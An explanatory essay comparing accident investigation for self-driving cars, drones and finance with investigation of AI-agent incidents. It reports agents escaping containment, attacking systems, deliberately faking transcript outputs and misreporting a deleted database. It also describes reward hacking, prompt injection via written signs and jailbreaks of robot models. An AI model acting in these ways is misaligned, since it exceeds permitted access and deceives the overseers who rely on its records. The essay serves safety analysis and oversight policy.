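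The other explanation is that investigators find what their records can show. The NTSB reconstructed what Uber's software detected at each moment, and a misclassified pedestrian is easy to see in such a record. METR (2026) collected incidents from public reports, private company reports and its own tests, and found that AI agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions. METR was looking for that behaviour, and agents leave written reasoning that may reveal it. Few driving systems leave a comparable record.

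The public record contains hints of goal errors in cars. In Waymo's school-bus defect, the software prioritised clearing the road for a bus over waiting for it, so it applied a goal badly rather than misreading the scene. It is unclear from Waymo's report which kind of error caused the work-zone failures. The car that tried to get round Highway Patrol vehicles may not have recognised the roadblock, or may have treated it as an obstacle to pass.

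Narrower goals probably explain most of the difference, because a planner that can only choose a path cannot tamper with its own score. This protection weakens when developers train a driving system by trial and error. OpenAI's post describes a program that learned to steer a boat in a racing game and kept circling to collect the same targets instead of finishing the race. The boat was simulated, but the program exploited its goal even though its task was to steer a vehicle.

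### Who gets to see the records

Aircraft operators must preserve wreckage and records, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can demand evidence. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* quotes Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI, who argue that no American agency has both the mandate and the expertise to do the same for an AI incident. As far as they knew, everyone who had examined the Hugging Face attack from OpenAI's side had done so with the company's consent.

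Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to study only the events of 7 to 13 July, although by OpenAI's own account, agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and went on attacking its systems until 19 July. Greenblatt says the agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs. The two groups took no payment and received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning, so their account of the agents' behaviour deserves considerable weight, but it isn't evidence of whether the repairs will work.

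Smaller incidents leave much less evidence. According to NDTV, Replit's chief executive promised a refund and a review by the company itself. The OECD's *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026), an entry in an international database of incidents, is largely an AI-generated summary of news coverage. It helps people find an incident but can't establish its cause.

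The lack of a physical body doesn't explain these gaps. Knight's failure was also purely a software failure, but finance already had a regulator with market access rules to enforce, and the SEC's order traces the fault to a single server. Failures of physical machines don't always get an independent inquiry either, since ispace investigated its own crash and Cruise hired the firms that examined its conduct.

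People investigating software failures often have more data than accident investigators. Hugging Face, for example, reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. But an agent that can write to its own records may falsify them. Greenblatt reports that over 7% of the transcripts contained outputs that agents had deliberately faked, though the fakes were easy to spot and looked like trials. A vehicle's recorder should therefore be kept where the driving software can't alter it.

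### Language models that plan for machines

A single machine can now have both kinds of failure. On 8 and 10 December 2025, the Perseverance rover followed routes planned by Claude, a language model from the AI company Anthropic. The rover drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 metres on the second, according to NASA (2026).

Claude worked on Earth, planning the Mars rover's route from orbital images and data on the slope of the ground. According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, Claude joined ten-metre segments into a path, criticised and revised its own work, and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language. Before sending the commands to Mars, JPL engineers ran them through a virtual copy of the rover, which checked more than 500,000 variables. During the drives, the rover's older navigation software could still steer around obstacles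 between the planned points.

Anthropic says that JPL's engineers reviewed Claude's plans and made minor changes. NASA's description of the route as made "without the input of human route planners" is therefore true only of the first draft. Pictures taken from the ground, which Claude had not received, showed sand ripples on both sides of a narrow corridor, so the engineers divided that stretch of the route more finely. The drives thus tested a model together with a simulator, human reviewers and separate navigation software. They are also a very small sample. Anthropic reports the engineers' estimate that the method will halve planning time, which is plausible, but the company has an interest in the result.

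Engineers have hours for these checks, and they need them. In 2009 the rover Spirit drove into soft sand and never got out.

Cars and drones leave no time for such a review. Developers are building vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and text and produce movements. *EMMA* (Hwang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a Waymo research model that writes a car's future positions as text. The model predicted routes well in recorded driving, but it could handle only a few camera frames at a time, used neither lidar nor radar, and needed a lot of computing power. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), from the chipmaker Nvidia, presents a model that also writes a reason for each manoeuvre. In difficult cases, it planned up to 12% more accurately than a version that only produced a path. In a test car it responded in 99 milliseconds, which is fast enough for driving but leaves no time for a person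 to approve each plan.

AI models that plan a vehicle's movements can make the usual physical mistakes, such as sending it to the wrong place. *UAV-VLA* (Sautenkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that plans drone flights from a written request and satellite images. The system placed its targets about 34 metres from their true positions on average, which could put a delivery on the wrong side of a motorway.

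They can also inherit failures from language models:

- **Following the wrong instructions.** A conventional sign reader can mistake one sign for another, but a language model may obey whatever a sign says. *CHAI* (Burbano and colleagues, 2025) tested this by placing written commands in the view of models for cars and drones, and reports success in roughly four out of five attempts against a driving model. *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (Robey and colleagues, 2024) used carefully worded requests to make a research driving model and two robots accept harmful tasks, often in every attempt. Neither study attacked a commercial robotaxi.
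- **Giving a false account.** Replit's agent was wrong about the database it had just deleted. A driving model might likewise report that it stopped for a pedestrian when it had reacted to a shadow. Nvidia's researchers used extra training to make their model's stated reasons agree better with its actions, so investigators shouldn't treat such reasons as a reliable record of the cause.
- **Refusing to give up.** A model trained to finish trips might keep looking for a way past a closed road, as OpenAI's agents kept looking for a way to pass an impossible test. No published road accident clearly shows this, but developers should test for it before they rely on such a model.

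The severity of these failures depends on what the model can control. If it only proposes a path, and a separate monitor rejects any path that comes too close to a detected person, a hostile sign can do only limited damage. A model that steers a two-tonne car and can also send messages, change the map or edit its own logs could do much of what OpenAI's agents did.

### What each field can borrow

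Developers of software agents could copy the operating limits of drones and cars, and enforce them automatically. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but nothing stopped the router when the account exceeded that limit, and the firm's monitoring screen didn't display the limits. Knight's purchases and sales added up to about $6.65 billion in 45 minutes. At a steady rate, the account would have passed $2 million in less than a second, and a cut-off at $100 million would have stopped the router after about 40 seconds. If the loss grew in proportion to the position, it would then have been around $7 million instead of $460 million.

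After the deletion, Replit adopted a limit of this kind by automatically separating test databases from live ones. If an agent can't reach the live database, protecting that database doesn't depend on the agent remembering the freeze. Agents also need a fallback. OpenAI lists the lack of a safe way out of difficult tasks among the causes of the Hugging Face attack. A driverless car that can't continue may pull over, and its designers count that as correct behaviour. A test for software agents could similarly give credit for reporting that a task seems impossible.

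Software-only AI should also borrow the practice of independent investigation from transport. Arnold and Llerena want a federal body modelled on the NTSB, with the power to demand documents and testimony. METR has called for independent inquiries into which safeguards were active, whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, and whether the developer's remedies address the cause. The Decoder reports that METR expects a full inquiry to take weeks or months, and narrower ones to supply basic facts sooner. The NTSB's preliminary reports already do this for crashes. Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions with a deadline of 1 October 2026, according to IAPP, but a Senate inquiry is a weaker substitute because a company's written answers don't replace access to its systems.

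An investigator should also look beyond the latest fault. Ten months before its collapse, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when it traded on test data by mistake. It fixed that problem without asking whether its other systems could send wrong orders. Waymo's successive freeway repairs were similarly narrow.

Compulsory reporting would reveal more such warnings. *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, from Rep. Nathaniel Moran's office, describes a bill that would make developers of the most advanced models report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the US Secretary of Commerce. Moran introduced it on 25 June 2026, and LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) records its referral to a House committee. A good reporting rule would require a company to disclose an agent's escape from a test environment even if it caused no damage, because reporting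 only harmful incidents would miss the warnings that come before any damage.

Makers of physical machines could borrow large-scale behavioural testing from AI developers. Developers can run a model through thousands of tasks and use other software to search the transcripts for forbidden behaviour as well as wrong answers. When OpenAI did this after the attack, it found that attempts to probe the test environment had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model. A carmaker could similarly track rule-breaking across software versions, including violations that hurt nobody.

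A week's trial with 30 cars would probably miss a fault that affects one stopped school bus in 500. Simulating 3,000 varied encounters would have only about a 1 in 400 chance of missing it, provided that the simulator reproduces whatever triggers the fault. Some scenarios should give the car a reason to break a rule, such as a destination just beyond a police roadblock. If the car goes round the roadblock, engineers can repeat the run with the police vehicles labelled correctly in the car's estimate of its surroundings. If the car then stops, the original error was in perception, but if it still drives on, the problem is in its goals.
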